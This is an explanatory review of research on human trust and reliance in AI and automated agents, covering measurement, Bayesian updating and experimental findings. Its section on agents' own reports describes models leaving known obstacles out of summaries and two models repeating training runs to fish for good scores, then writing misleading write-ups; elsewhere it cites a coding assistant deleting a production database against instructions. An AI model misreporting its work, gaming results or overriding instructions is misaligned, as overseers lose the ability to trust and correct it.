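# Human trust in AI agents and the agents' actual performance

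## Performance, trust and reliance, and how each is measured

Researchers in psychology, engineering and computer science study trust in automation, or how people come to depend on machines that advise them or act for them. The field began with aircraft, factories and military systems, and now includes chatbots and other software built on language models. The word "agent" covers all of these, from a simple alarm to a program that books flights by itself. Much of the research is about whether people's ratings of an agent match its performance, and whether people rely most on the agents that perform best.

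Suppose a navigation app suggests a route for each of a driver's 100 trips, and its route is the fastest on 80 of them. The app's performance, meaning how well it does its task by an outside measure, is 80%. A researcher asks the driver how far she trusts the app, and her answer, 6 out of 10, is a trust rating. She takes the suggested route on 70 of the trips and her own on the other 30, so her reliance is 70%.

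These figures can be linked in three ways. Her trust may depend on the app's performance, if she has noticed how often it is right. Her reliance may depend on her trust. Her reliance may also depend on performance, with little influence from her overall rating, if she has learned that the app does badly near the harbour and ignores it there. One link can be present when another is absent. For example, she may judge the app quite accurately and still drive her own way because she likes the coast road.

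### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Most later work starts from this definition. Earlier writers had used the word for an expectation, for a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and for the act of depending on someone. Lee and See classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

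The separation matters because, in their words, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task unaided. As these factors would suggest, studies often find only a low correlation between trust and reliance.

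Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard names for two ways reliance can go wrong in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly, and disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

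Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the agent can actually do. Trust above the agent's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See add two properties that are easy to confuse with calibration. Resolution is how finely trust separates better agents from worse ones. A user who gives every app between 5 and 6 out of 10, good or bad, has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver who doubts the app only near the harbour, or only during roadworks, has high specificity. Later researchers also apply the word calibration to reliance, asking whether people follow an agent when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong.

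### Performance is more than one number

Studies of decision aids, such as programs that flag suspicious X-rays, usually measure performance as reliability, the share of cases in which the aid is right. This average does not distinguish between kinds of error. An alarm can miss a real danger or sound when there is none, and Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which become more likely when designers overlook how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the other hours is right in 99% of hours. Yet about ten of every eleven times it sounds, nothing is wrong. A crew that begins to ignore the alarm is responding to this high share of false alarms, which the 99% figure does not show.

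The problem grows with language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve measures besides average accuracy, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They call the whole set "reliability", using the word more broadly than decision-aid studies do. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements on these measures.

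Their formula for consistency of outcome can give different scores to agents with the same average success rate. The tester runs each task several times, takes the share of successful runs, *p*, and computes (2*p* − 1)². The score is the mean over all tasks. For example, two agents might both succeed in 80% of runs on ten tasks. One always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, so *p* is either 1 or 0 and the score is 1. The other solves each task in 80% of runs, so its score is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. A user of the first agent can learn which two tasks to do herself, but a user of the second can't, because it can fail at any of the ten.

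Average accuracy also does not distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A user whose trust seems too low for an agent's accuracy may be responding to its erratic behaviour or to a single serious failure.

### Trust ratings

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, though *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also describes physiological signals such as skin conductance, which tends to fall as trust rises. The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, published in 2000. Users rate twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system is dependable", from 1 to 7. The trust score is the mean of the twelve ratings, after reversing those for the five negative statements.

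*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this scale works for present-day AI. In the first study, 270 people in the United States read a short description of a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical diagnosis app. Half read a version in which the agent performed well, and half read one in which it performed badly. Mean trust was 1.6 to 2 points higher for the good version, depending on the agent, and trust scores strongly predicted whether people said they would use the agent. The scale can therefore detect a large difference in performance when a text describes it explicitly. However, the participants never used the agents, and people who intend to follow advice may not do so.

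Lee and See describe three grounds for trust: what the agent does, how it works, and what its makers built it for. A trust score that includes statements about deception and integrity covers well beyond what the agent does. A phone-plan assistant could find good plans and still get a low score from a user who suspects that sponsors pay for its top results.

Comparing ratings between studies is harder still, because the same score can mean different things in different experiments. McGrath and colleagues cite a review that counted 30 trust scales and found that researchers most often wrote their own measure, in many cases a single question. Even established scales may not measure the same attitude. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* compared the twelve-item scale with one based on Lee and See's framework and found the two only weakly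 related.

### Counting reliance

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can measure it directly. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the agent's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the agent's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance the user moved from their first estimate divided by the distance from that estimate to the advice. Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5. The delegation rate is the share of tasks that a user hands over to the agent without first seeing its output.

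None of these counts shows whether the user was wise to follow. For that, researchers split the cases by whether the agent was right. As *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) sets out the terms, a user who follows incorrect advice over-relies, and one who does not follow correct advice under-relies. As conditional probabilities:

- over-reliance = P(user follows the advice | the advice is wrong)
- under-reliance = P(user rejects the advice | the advice is right)

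In a task with one right answer, rejecting correct advice leaves the user wrong.

Different measures can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose that for each of 100 yes-or-no questions, a user gives an initial answer, sees the agent's advice, and then gives a final answer.

| User's first answer | Agent's advice | User's final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 50 |
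| wrong | right | right | 18 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 12 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 |
| right | wrong | right | 6 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |

The user's final answer matched the agent's in 82 of 100 cases, an agreement rate of 82%. The user and agent disagreed at first in 40 cases, and the user switched to the agent's answer in 22 of them, a switch rate of 55%. The agent was wrong in 20 cases, and the user ended up agreeing with it in 14 of them, so over-reliance was 70%. The agent was right in the other 80 cases, and the user ended up disagreeing with it in 12 of them, so under-reliance was 15%.

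The agent misled the user in only four of the fourteen cases behind the 70% figure. In the other ten, the user had the same wrong answer before seeing any advice. Because of this overlap, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues propose two different measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Relative AI reliance is the share of answers the user corrected among cases in which the user began wrong and the agent was right, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of answers the user kept among cases in which the user began right and the agent was wrong, here 6 of 10, also 60%.

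Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found 13 that measured over-reliance, 8 that measured under-reliance and 10 that used relative AI reliance. Their formula for over-reliance counts only right answers that the user changed to wrong ones, and divides by all initial disagreements. By that formula, the user in the table has an over-reliance of 4 out of 40, or 10%, compared with 70% by the conditional probability. Over-reliance figures from different papers may not be comparable, because their denominators can differ.

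Agreement with an AI can be a poor measure of its effect on decisions. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners across four diagnostic tasks. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on the decisions varied widely between tasks. In reading MRI scans, the odds that a clinician kept a wrong answer against correct advice were about seven times the odds that the clinician corrected it. An agreement rate cannot capture this because it ignores the first answer. The switch rate uses the first answer but counts changes for the worse and for the better alike.

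Some measures require users to answer alone before they see the AI's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. This differs from everyday uses such as navigation, where few drivers write down a route before they open the app. Committing to an answer may well make people more reluctant to change it. Nearly all the experiments used lay participants or online crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that the research has largely overlooked realistic decisions.

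Benk and Sokol (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They point out that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI. A typical experiment varies how trustworthy the agent is and records how much people rely on it. Li and colleagues, for example, list agreement, compliance and delegation among the measures of trust. Campagner and colleagues also object to this practice, because they consider trusting an agent to be different from believing it is right in a particular case.

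The objection is sound. If an experimenter counts following the agent as trust, the link from trust to reliance holds by definition, so the experiment cannot test it. The experiment still provides evidence on the direct link from performance to reliance. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, concludes that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgment either.

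Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense only where someone can say whether the advice was correct. A hiker who asks for the shortest path can check the answer against a map, but one who asks which path to take as a storm comes in may never learn whether the advice was good. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, which are the kind most experiments set.

### Across agents, across users and over time

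Researchers can test several versions of the question "Does trust track performance?" Suppose three users each try four agents, with accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and rate their trust in each agent on a 10-point scale. The last column gives the share of advice that each user followed across all four agents.

| | 60% agent | 70% agent | 80% agent | 90% agent | Mean rating | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
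| User A | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 70% |
| User B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 50% |
| User C | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 70% |
| Mean | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 63% |

Across agents, the mean trust rating rises from 3.5 to 6.5, one point for every ten percentage points of accuracy, so the correlation between trust and accuracy is 1. The users are still not well calibrated. If 10 on the scale means "always right", the 90% agent should get a 9, but its mean rating is 6.5, and the ratings of the other agents are also 2.5 points too low. Correlation depends on the order and relative spacing of the ratings, so a constant error does not change it. Because a trust scale has no natural unit, calibration is easier to check with perceived accuracy, the user's own estimate of how often the agent is right.

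Across users, however, the same table shows zero correlation between trust and reliance. Users with mean ratings of 4, 5 and 6 followed 70, 50 and 70% of the advice, so the least and most trusting users relied on it equally. All three may still have followed the better agents more. For example, users A and C could have followed the four agents 55, 65, 75 and 85% of the time, and user B 35, 45, 55 and 65%. The totals in the last column would be the same, but reliance would rise exactly in step with trust across agents.

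Many experiments give each participant only one agent, so differences between people can hide differences between agents. Suppose user A had tried only the 80% agent, user B only the 70% agent and user C only the 60% agent. All three would have given a rating of 4.5, and trust would have seemed unrelated to performance. Large samples and random assignment reduce this risk, but people do differ in how they trust. *Trust in automation* (2015), a review of 127 studies, separates a person's general disposition to trust from trust that depends on the situation and trust learned from experience. Lee and See also report that some people's trust changes substantially as an agent's capability changes, while other people's trust hardly changes.

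A user's trust can distinguish between agents and still fail to follow changes in one agent over time. If a faulty update cuts the 80% agent to 60% for a month and user B still rates it 5.5, user B's trust has not tracked performance over that month, however well it separated the four agents at the start. A single questionnaire at the end of a session cannot detect this lag. Partly for this reason, McGrath and colleagues built a three-item version of the trust scale that researchers could repeat during a task without interrupting the user for long.

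## How people judge an agent's accuracy from experience

Perceived accuracy, a user's estimate of how often an agent is right, starts from an expectation. Someone who opens a new navigation app may assume that it will find the fastest route on about eight trips in ten, because earlier apps did. The driver then raises or lowers this estimate after each trip. The result can be wrong because the first expectation was wrong, the trips were too few or unrepresentative, or the driver gave them too much or too little weight.

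### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule gives the estimate that a perfectly consistent learner would reach from a given starting expectation. Researchers often write that expectation as a Beta distribution, which works like a tally of imagined past answers. Beta(8,2) stands for eight right answers and two wrong ones, so its mean is 80%. The learner then adds each real answer to the tally. If the agent gets 6 of its first 10 tasks right, the tally becomes 14 right and 6 wrong, and the estimate falls to 14/20, or 70%. If it gets 60 of its first 100 right, the estimate falls to 68/110, or about 62%. The agent was right 60% of the time in both cases, but the second estimate is closer to 60% because 100 real answers outweigh the ten imagined ones, whereas ten real answers only equal them in weight.

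Under this rule, each new answer moves the estimate by (*f* − *m*)/(*n* + 1), where *m* is the current estimate, *n* is the number of cases in the tally, and *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the estimate is 80% based on ten cases, a right answer raises it by about 2 points and a wrong one lowers it by about 7. A user who reacts four times as strongly to an error as to a success may therefore be reasoning correctly, because errors are more surprising to someone who expects few of them. If the user held the 80% estimate more firmly, with a tally of 100 cases, an error would lower it by less than one point.

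### An experiment with three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's estimates with this benchmark. In the study, 240 US adults worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. Each participant did all three tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 30% were right in the grammar task, 60% in the travel task and 90% in the picture task.

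For each question, participants either answered it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and their own, if they had given one, and estimated from 0 to 100 the chance that the AI would get the next question right. Participants earned a bonus for good performance.

To apply Bayes' rule, the researchers also needed to know how firmly each person held their starting estimate. They asked each person what their estimate would be if the AI's next answer were right, and what it would be if the answer were wrong. Under the rule, the two replies differ by 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of cases the starting estimate is worth. For example, if someone starts at 80% and replies 82% and 73%, the difference is nine points, so *n* is about ten.

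Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. The slope was 0.52, where 1 would mean a full Bayesian update and 0 no reaction. Someone who started from Beta(8,2), which has a mean of 80%, and then saw 6 right answers in 10 would end at 70% under Bayes' rule, but at 75% if they moved half as far. The benchmark came from participants' own predictions, so they in effect reacted less than they had said they would.

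Noise may explain some of this shortfall, because random error in the hypothetical replies tends to pull a slope towards zero. Many of those replies were inconsistent, and the strictest quality checks left only 3,430 usable updates from 7,200 trials. Still, the slope was between 0.47 and 0.49 when the researchers loosened the checks or replaced faulty replies with standard tallies of 5, 10 or 20 cases.

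Slow updating keeps people's estimates close to where they began, so it can make them overestimate a poor agent as well as underestimate a good one. Suppose a user brings the same Beta(8,2) expectation, which has a mean of 80%, to two of these tasks and moves half as far from it as Bayes' rule implies. After 3 right answers in 10 on grammar, Bayes' rule gives 55%, but the user's estimate is about 68%, far above the true 30%. After 9 right answers in 10 on pictures, Bayes' rule gives 85%, and the user's estimate is about 83%, somewhat below the true 90%.

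Estimates also carried over between tasks. People whose estimates were ten points higher at the end of one task began the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This standard seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks and good answers in one are at least weak evidence of general competence.

Part of the link could also be because some people give high numbers on every question. Starting estimates were about eight points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation. But in an analysis that left out people's final estimates, the AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted people's starting estimates in the next. Task order was random, so experience with the AI probably affected what people expected of it in other tasks.

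People acted on these estimates. In an analysis that included both the estimate and participants' self-confidence, a ten-point rise in the estimate raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while a ten-point rise in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Participants delegated more often in the travel and picture tasks than in grammar, where the AI was worst. They may have been responding to the AI's accuracy, but each accuracy level belonged to only one task, so the task itself could also explain the difference. For example, people may have kept the grammar questions because they felt able to judge a sentence themselves.

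The AI's accuracy within each task never changed, but a real agent can get better or worse. Suppose an agent gets 90 of its first 100 tasks right, and then an update cuts its accuracy to 60%. If it gets 12 of the next 20 tasks right, a user who started with a Beta(8,2) prior and weighted all 120 results equally would still estimate its accuracy at about 85%. Biswas and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), as evidence that people's beliefs often lag behind true performance.

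There is evidence that people give extra weight to an agent's recent answers. This helps a user notice sooner when the agent's accuracy changes, but it also makes the user's estimate fluctuate when accuracy is constant. An agent that is always 60% accurate will often get 4 or 8 of its last 10 tasks right by chance. Whether trust ratings follow such changes is a separate question.

### Do people underestimate imperfect agents?

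*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which people often underestimate the accuracy of imperfect aids. In one of these experiments, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told each group of participants in a simulated warehouse that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. The groups that heard 60% and 75% underestimated its reliability, and the group that heard 90% estimated it more accurately.

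A low starting expectation can explain the 60% group's estimates, but not those of the 75% group, who had the correct figure from the start and still ended below it. They may have doubted the figure or given the agent's errors too much weight. If the 90% group did the same, their estimates were better because this mistake partly offset a starting figure that was too high.

In a simulated X-ray task, Pop and colleagues changed an aid's reliability from 100% to 80% for some participants and from 60% to 80% for others, and kept it at 80% for a third group. Participants adjusted their estimates of its reliability when the aid changed, and those with high expectations of automation were more sensitive to the change. Merritt and colleagues found no evidence that people who adjusted their estimates more did better at the task or caught more of the aid's failures. This may be because an overall estimate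 is of limited use in a particular case. A radiologist who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time still has to work out which scans it gets wrong.

Three further experiments tested this with loan decisions, X-ray assessments and a simulated chemical plant. Each had about 270 to 280 participants, who received recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision-support program or a human expert. Half saw only correct recommendations, while the other half saw one obvious mistake, which reduced the adviser's accuracy to 90%. On average, participants estimated its accuracy at 85% in the loan task, 77% in the X-ray task and 75% in the chemical plant task.

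The paper calls these figures underestimates, but part of the gap is reasonable. A user who starts with a Beta(8,2) prior should estimate 90% after seeing ten right answers in ten, and 85% after seeing nine. In the loan task, the two groups' averages were only slightly lower, at 86% and 83%. The gaps in the other two tasks are too large to explain this way, unless participants began with lower expectations there.

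The scale also lowers average estimates for very good agents. Nobody can answer above 100%, so when an agent is nearly always right, careless or uncertain answers can be far off only by being too low. Most evidence of underestimation comes from aids that were right at least three-quarters of the time, so it doesn't show that people also underestimate poor agents. Slow updating from a high expectation should lead people to overestimate them.

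### The perfect automation schema

A common explanation for underestimation is the "perfect automation schema", the idea that people expect machines to be faultless but know that humans make mistakes. If this is right, people should start with higher expectations of a machine than of a human adviser, and the same error should lower their opinion of the machine more, perhaps enough that they rate it below the human.

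In many experiments, participants expected more of technical aids than of human ones. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people were less willing to rely on an aid after it made errors, even though using it might have improved their diagnoses. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Biswas and colleagues describe the resulting loss of trust as larger than Bayesian updating would produce.

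A steep fall in trust after an error is weak evidence for the schema, because Bayes' rule predicts one whenever expectations are high. The evidence would be stronger if users ended up trusting the machine less than a human with the same record. A user who holds both initial expectations equally firmly should, after identical evidence, still have more trust in the adviser they trusted more at the start.

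Even this result could be reasonable if the user held the expectation about the machine less firmly. Suppose a user expects 95% accuracy from a machine but gives that expectation the weight of only two observed cases, and expects 80% from a human with the weight of ten. After one error, the estimate falls to 63% for the machine and 73% for the human. Holding an expectation less firmly could be reasonable for software, because one error may be the first sign of a fault that will recur.

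The experiments with loans, X-rays and the chemical plant contradicted both predictions. In all three, participants trusted the human expert more than the AI or the conventional program. In the X-ray task, mean trust was 83 for the human, 66 for the AI and 70 for the program. A mistake lowered ratings, but no more for the machines than for the human. In the loan task, the type of adviser did not affect perceived accuracy. The researchers suggest that their results fit an "imperfect automation schema" instead.

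The results may conflict because these researchers presented the human adviser as an expert in the subject, while earlier studies used less qualified human partners. People can rate the same machine much lower when they compare it with a radiologist than when they compare it with a novice. Participants may also have doubted that a human was advising them, a weakness the earlier studies share. Overall, the evidence does not show that people generally believe machines never fail. People's expectations seem to depend on the task and on whom they compare the machine with.

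### How much a small sample can show

Even a user who updates perfectly can't reliably judge an agent's accuracy from a few tasks. An agent with a true accuracy of 80% will get 6 or fewer of its first 10 tasks right about 12% of the time, but it will almost never get 60 or fewer right out of 100. This is why the Bayesian estimate in the first example stayed at 70% after 10 tasks but fell to 62% after 100.

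It is even harder for a user to tell which of two agents is more accurate, for example after watching one that is right 80% of the time and another that is right 70%, on separate tasks of equal difficulty.

| Tasks seen from each agent | 80% agent has more right answers | Tie | 70% agent has more right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| 20 | 71% | 11% | 18% |
| 100 | 94% | 2% | 4% |

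When two agents' accuracy differs by ten percentage points, the better agent has the better record after 20 tasks each only about 71% of the time. Almost one user in five would see the worse agent do better, and would be right to rate it higher on that evidence. Many experiments give participants only 10 to 30 cases with an agent. If participants' estimates don't distinguish two such agents, much of the reason could be the small number of cases they saw.

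These calculations treat the outcome of each task as independent, but errors often cluster. For example, an agent may always fail at the same two kinds of task. A user who sees twenty tasks of one kind then learns little about how the agent does on other kinds, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of tasks.

The user must also credit each answer to the right agent. Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to sort shapes with two aids, each shown on screen as a different avatar. One aid was right in 82% of trials and the other in 50%, which is chance level. Students used each aid in a separate session of 400 trials and got feedback after every trial. They responded more slowly with the less accurate aid than with no aid. In a second experiment, three aids of different reliability alternated at random, and an aid's reliability affected students' performance less than in the first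 experiment.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that students had more trouble learning how reliable the aids were when the aids alternated. This is an inference, because they measured speed and accuracy and did not ask the students to estimate reliability. Learning which of several agents is better also depends on how often people try each one.

### Missing feedback

In most of these experiments, participants learned whether the agent had been right. In everyday use, feedback is often incomplete, and errors can be much easier to notice than successes. A driver who gets stuck in traffic knows that the navigation app's route was bad, but a driver who has an ordinary trip does not know whether another route would have been faster.

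Users can underestimate or overestimate an agent's accuracy, depending on which results they don't see. Suppose an agent is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the user notices all 20 errors but can confirm only half of the right answers. The user has seen 40 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 67%. If the user notices only half of the errors and assumes that every other answer was right, the agent appears to be 90% accurate.

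Without feedback, users can still compare the agent's answers with their own, but this works badly when the users are often wrong. In the previous section's example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the agent was right 80 times but agreed with the user's first answer only 60 times. A user who treated every disagreement as the agent's error would estimate its accuracy at 60%. Shared mistakes raise the estimate, because the user takes them for right answers. For this reason, Biswas and colleagues gave participants full feedback. They argue that without it, researchers could not separate changes in beliefs about the AI from uncertainty about the task or about participants' own accuracy.

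Low estimates of an agent's accuracy may also last longer than high ones, because a user who gives up on the agent after a bad start no longer sees results that could correct the estimate. A user who expects too much keeps using the agent and seeing its results. Participants in the three-task experiment didn't have this problem, because they saw the AI's answer even when they chose to answer themselves.

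Some modern tools give quick feedback. Code either runs or fails, and a search tool may give citations that the user can open. These checks catch only some errors, since a program can run and still give the wrong result.

### When the agent's own report is the main evidence

An agent that works for hours usually ends with a written summary, which may be all the user reads. The user's estimate of the agent's accuracy then depends on how candidly it reports its failures as well as on how often it succeeds. Suppose one agent completes 70 of 100 tasks and reports success on those 70 and on 15 of its 30 failures. Another completes 75 and reports all 25 failures. Users who rely on the reports would put the first agent's accuracy at 85% and the second's at 75%, and so prefer the worse agent.

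OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes safety tests of two new models. The models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, an agent might finish a financial summary without a file it needed but could not open, and not mention the gap, so the user would count a partial failure as a success.

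Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared agents' reports with their actual results on a research project. Their organisation, Epoch AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new method for improving a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper by humans that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

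The write-ups by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a better impression of their work than their transcripts did. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If someone runs a useless method five times and keeps only the best result, that result will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too high. In their transcripts, the models reasoned that the repeats would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted them.

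The write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye consider the write-ups misleading but not directly untrue, and say it is unclear how far the models were cheating deliberately. Either way, a reader who checked each sentence for false statements would not discover what was missing. The researchers had to examine every result themselves, which they say makes AI less useful for such research.

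## Do trust ratings follow an agent's performance?

On average, people give higher trust ratings to agents that perform better, but the size of the effect varies widely between studies. Trust ratings can also change independently of perceived accuracy, because they reflect more than how often an agent is right.

### The average effect

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) combined earlier research on trust in robots. Of the 29 studies they found, 10 reported usable correlations and 11 reported usable comparisons between groups. The last column of the table gives differences in trust, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread.

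| Influence on trust | Mean correlation (studies) | Mean difference (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's other attributes, such as its personality | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Human characteristics | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Environment, such as the type of task | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

A correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust. A difference of 0.71 standard deviations means that if one person works with the better robot and another with the worse one, the first will give the higher rating about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if performance had no effect.

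Performance had the largest effect in both columns, but the evidence is limited. The 0.71 comes from only two experiments, although their results were close. The results of the five correlational studies varied so much that chance differences between their samples could explain only about 3% of the variation. Performance may have mattered a great deal in some of these studies and hardly at all in others, in which case the average describes neither group well. Hancock and colleagues also left out decision aids, and nearly all the studies measured trust only once, after the session.

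Reactions to military robots can differ widely. One bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. SWORD, an armed robot that arrived in Iraq in 2007, was fully operational, but soldiers never used it there because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended this work from robots to automation in general. It drew on 30 studies with 164 comparisons between groups and 16 studies with 63 correlations. Factors related to the automation had a mean correlation of 0.41 with trust and changed it by 0.53 standard deviations. These figures cover more than performance, since the corresponding category in the earlier analysis also included a robot's appearance and personality.

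For characteristics of the user, the two figures were 0.16 and 0.49. The second is much higher than the −0.02 in the earlier analysis, which came from two experiments with conflicting results. Hancock and colleagues had warned that their result might reflect a shortage of studies. Trust ratings therefore seem to depend on the user as well as on what the agent does.

### Reputation against experience

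Before people use an agent, they can judge it only by what others tell them. Becker, Spannagl and colleagues (2025), in *Performance rather than reputation affects humans' trust towards an artificial agent*, tested how long such information matters. In their study, 253 people played a cooperative version of Tetris with a virtual agent. The researchers gave the agent a high or low reputation, and it then played well or badly.

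An agent's reputation affected trust ratings before the game, but its performance overrode reputation as soon as play began. Ratings after the game depended on how well the agent had played. They changed most when reputation and performance conflicted, as we would expect if people replace a mistaken expectation with what they have seen.

Mistakes are easy to see in Tetris, because a badly placed block leaves a gap that stays on the screen. The experiment also compared only a good agent with a bad one, so it can't show whether people would give higher trust ratings to the better of two similarly skilled agents. Software buyers more often have to compare agents that are similar in skill.

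Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach studied a similar conflict in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), using stated accuracy in place of reputation. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected their trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on what they observed.

These results are compatible. A Bayesian would give a vague reputation only as much weight as a few observed cases, so a short game should be enough to override it. A figure from a test on thousands of cases should carry far more weight, and a user's first ten results should hardly matter unless the user's tasks differ from those in the test.

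### Three agents in one search task

Most people who rate an agent have used other agents, and this may affect their ratings. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, asked 80 people to work with three agents in turn. In each 20-second round, the participant moved a spotlight over a hidden grid of 49 circles to count the ones with odd-coloured centres. An agent searched the same grid and reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it had crossed. Each agent had its own colour, so participants could learn which was which.

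After each round, participants estimated the total number of odd circles, saw the true number, and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 9. Seeing the true number let them tell when an agent's count was much too low. The three agents alternated for 42 participants, while the other 38 worked with each agent for 21 rounds before moving on to the next. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest was 0 and their highest was 1.

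| Share of its finds the agent reported | Mean trust, agents alternating | Mean trust, one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Average trust rose with capability in both groups, with the same gap of 0.35 between the worst and best agents. But capability explained only 18% of the variation in individual ratings when the agents alternated and 20% when they came one at a time.

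Some of the remaining variation was probably reasonable. The agents swept the grid row by row, moved at random, or went straight to each odd circle. An agent that moved at random could miss part of the grid even if it reported everything it found, so its actual performance changed from round to round. An earlier analysis by two of the researchers also found that people gave higher ratings to agents whose paths were easier to understand.

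Earlier rounds affected ratings too. A model that used only the current agent's capability predicted the alternating group's average rating with a typical error of 0.097. Adding information from earlier rounds reduced the error to 0.067. In the other group, it reduced the error from 0.062 to 0.048. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that participants may have given extra weight to recent experience. Another possible explanation is that participants compared each agent with the previous one, since a mediocre agent can look good straight after a poor one.

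The evidence about order is weaker than the evidence about capability. Everyone in a group saw the same rounds in the same sequence, so a dip in trust could be a reaction to one awkward grid. The model fitted to the alternating group also predicted the other group's ratings slightly less accurately than capability alone did.

### Plans that look right

Language-model agents often show users a plan before they act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people's trust depends on the quality of such plans. In the study, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, for six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later to whether they trusted the execution.

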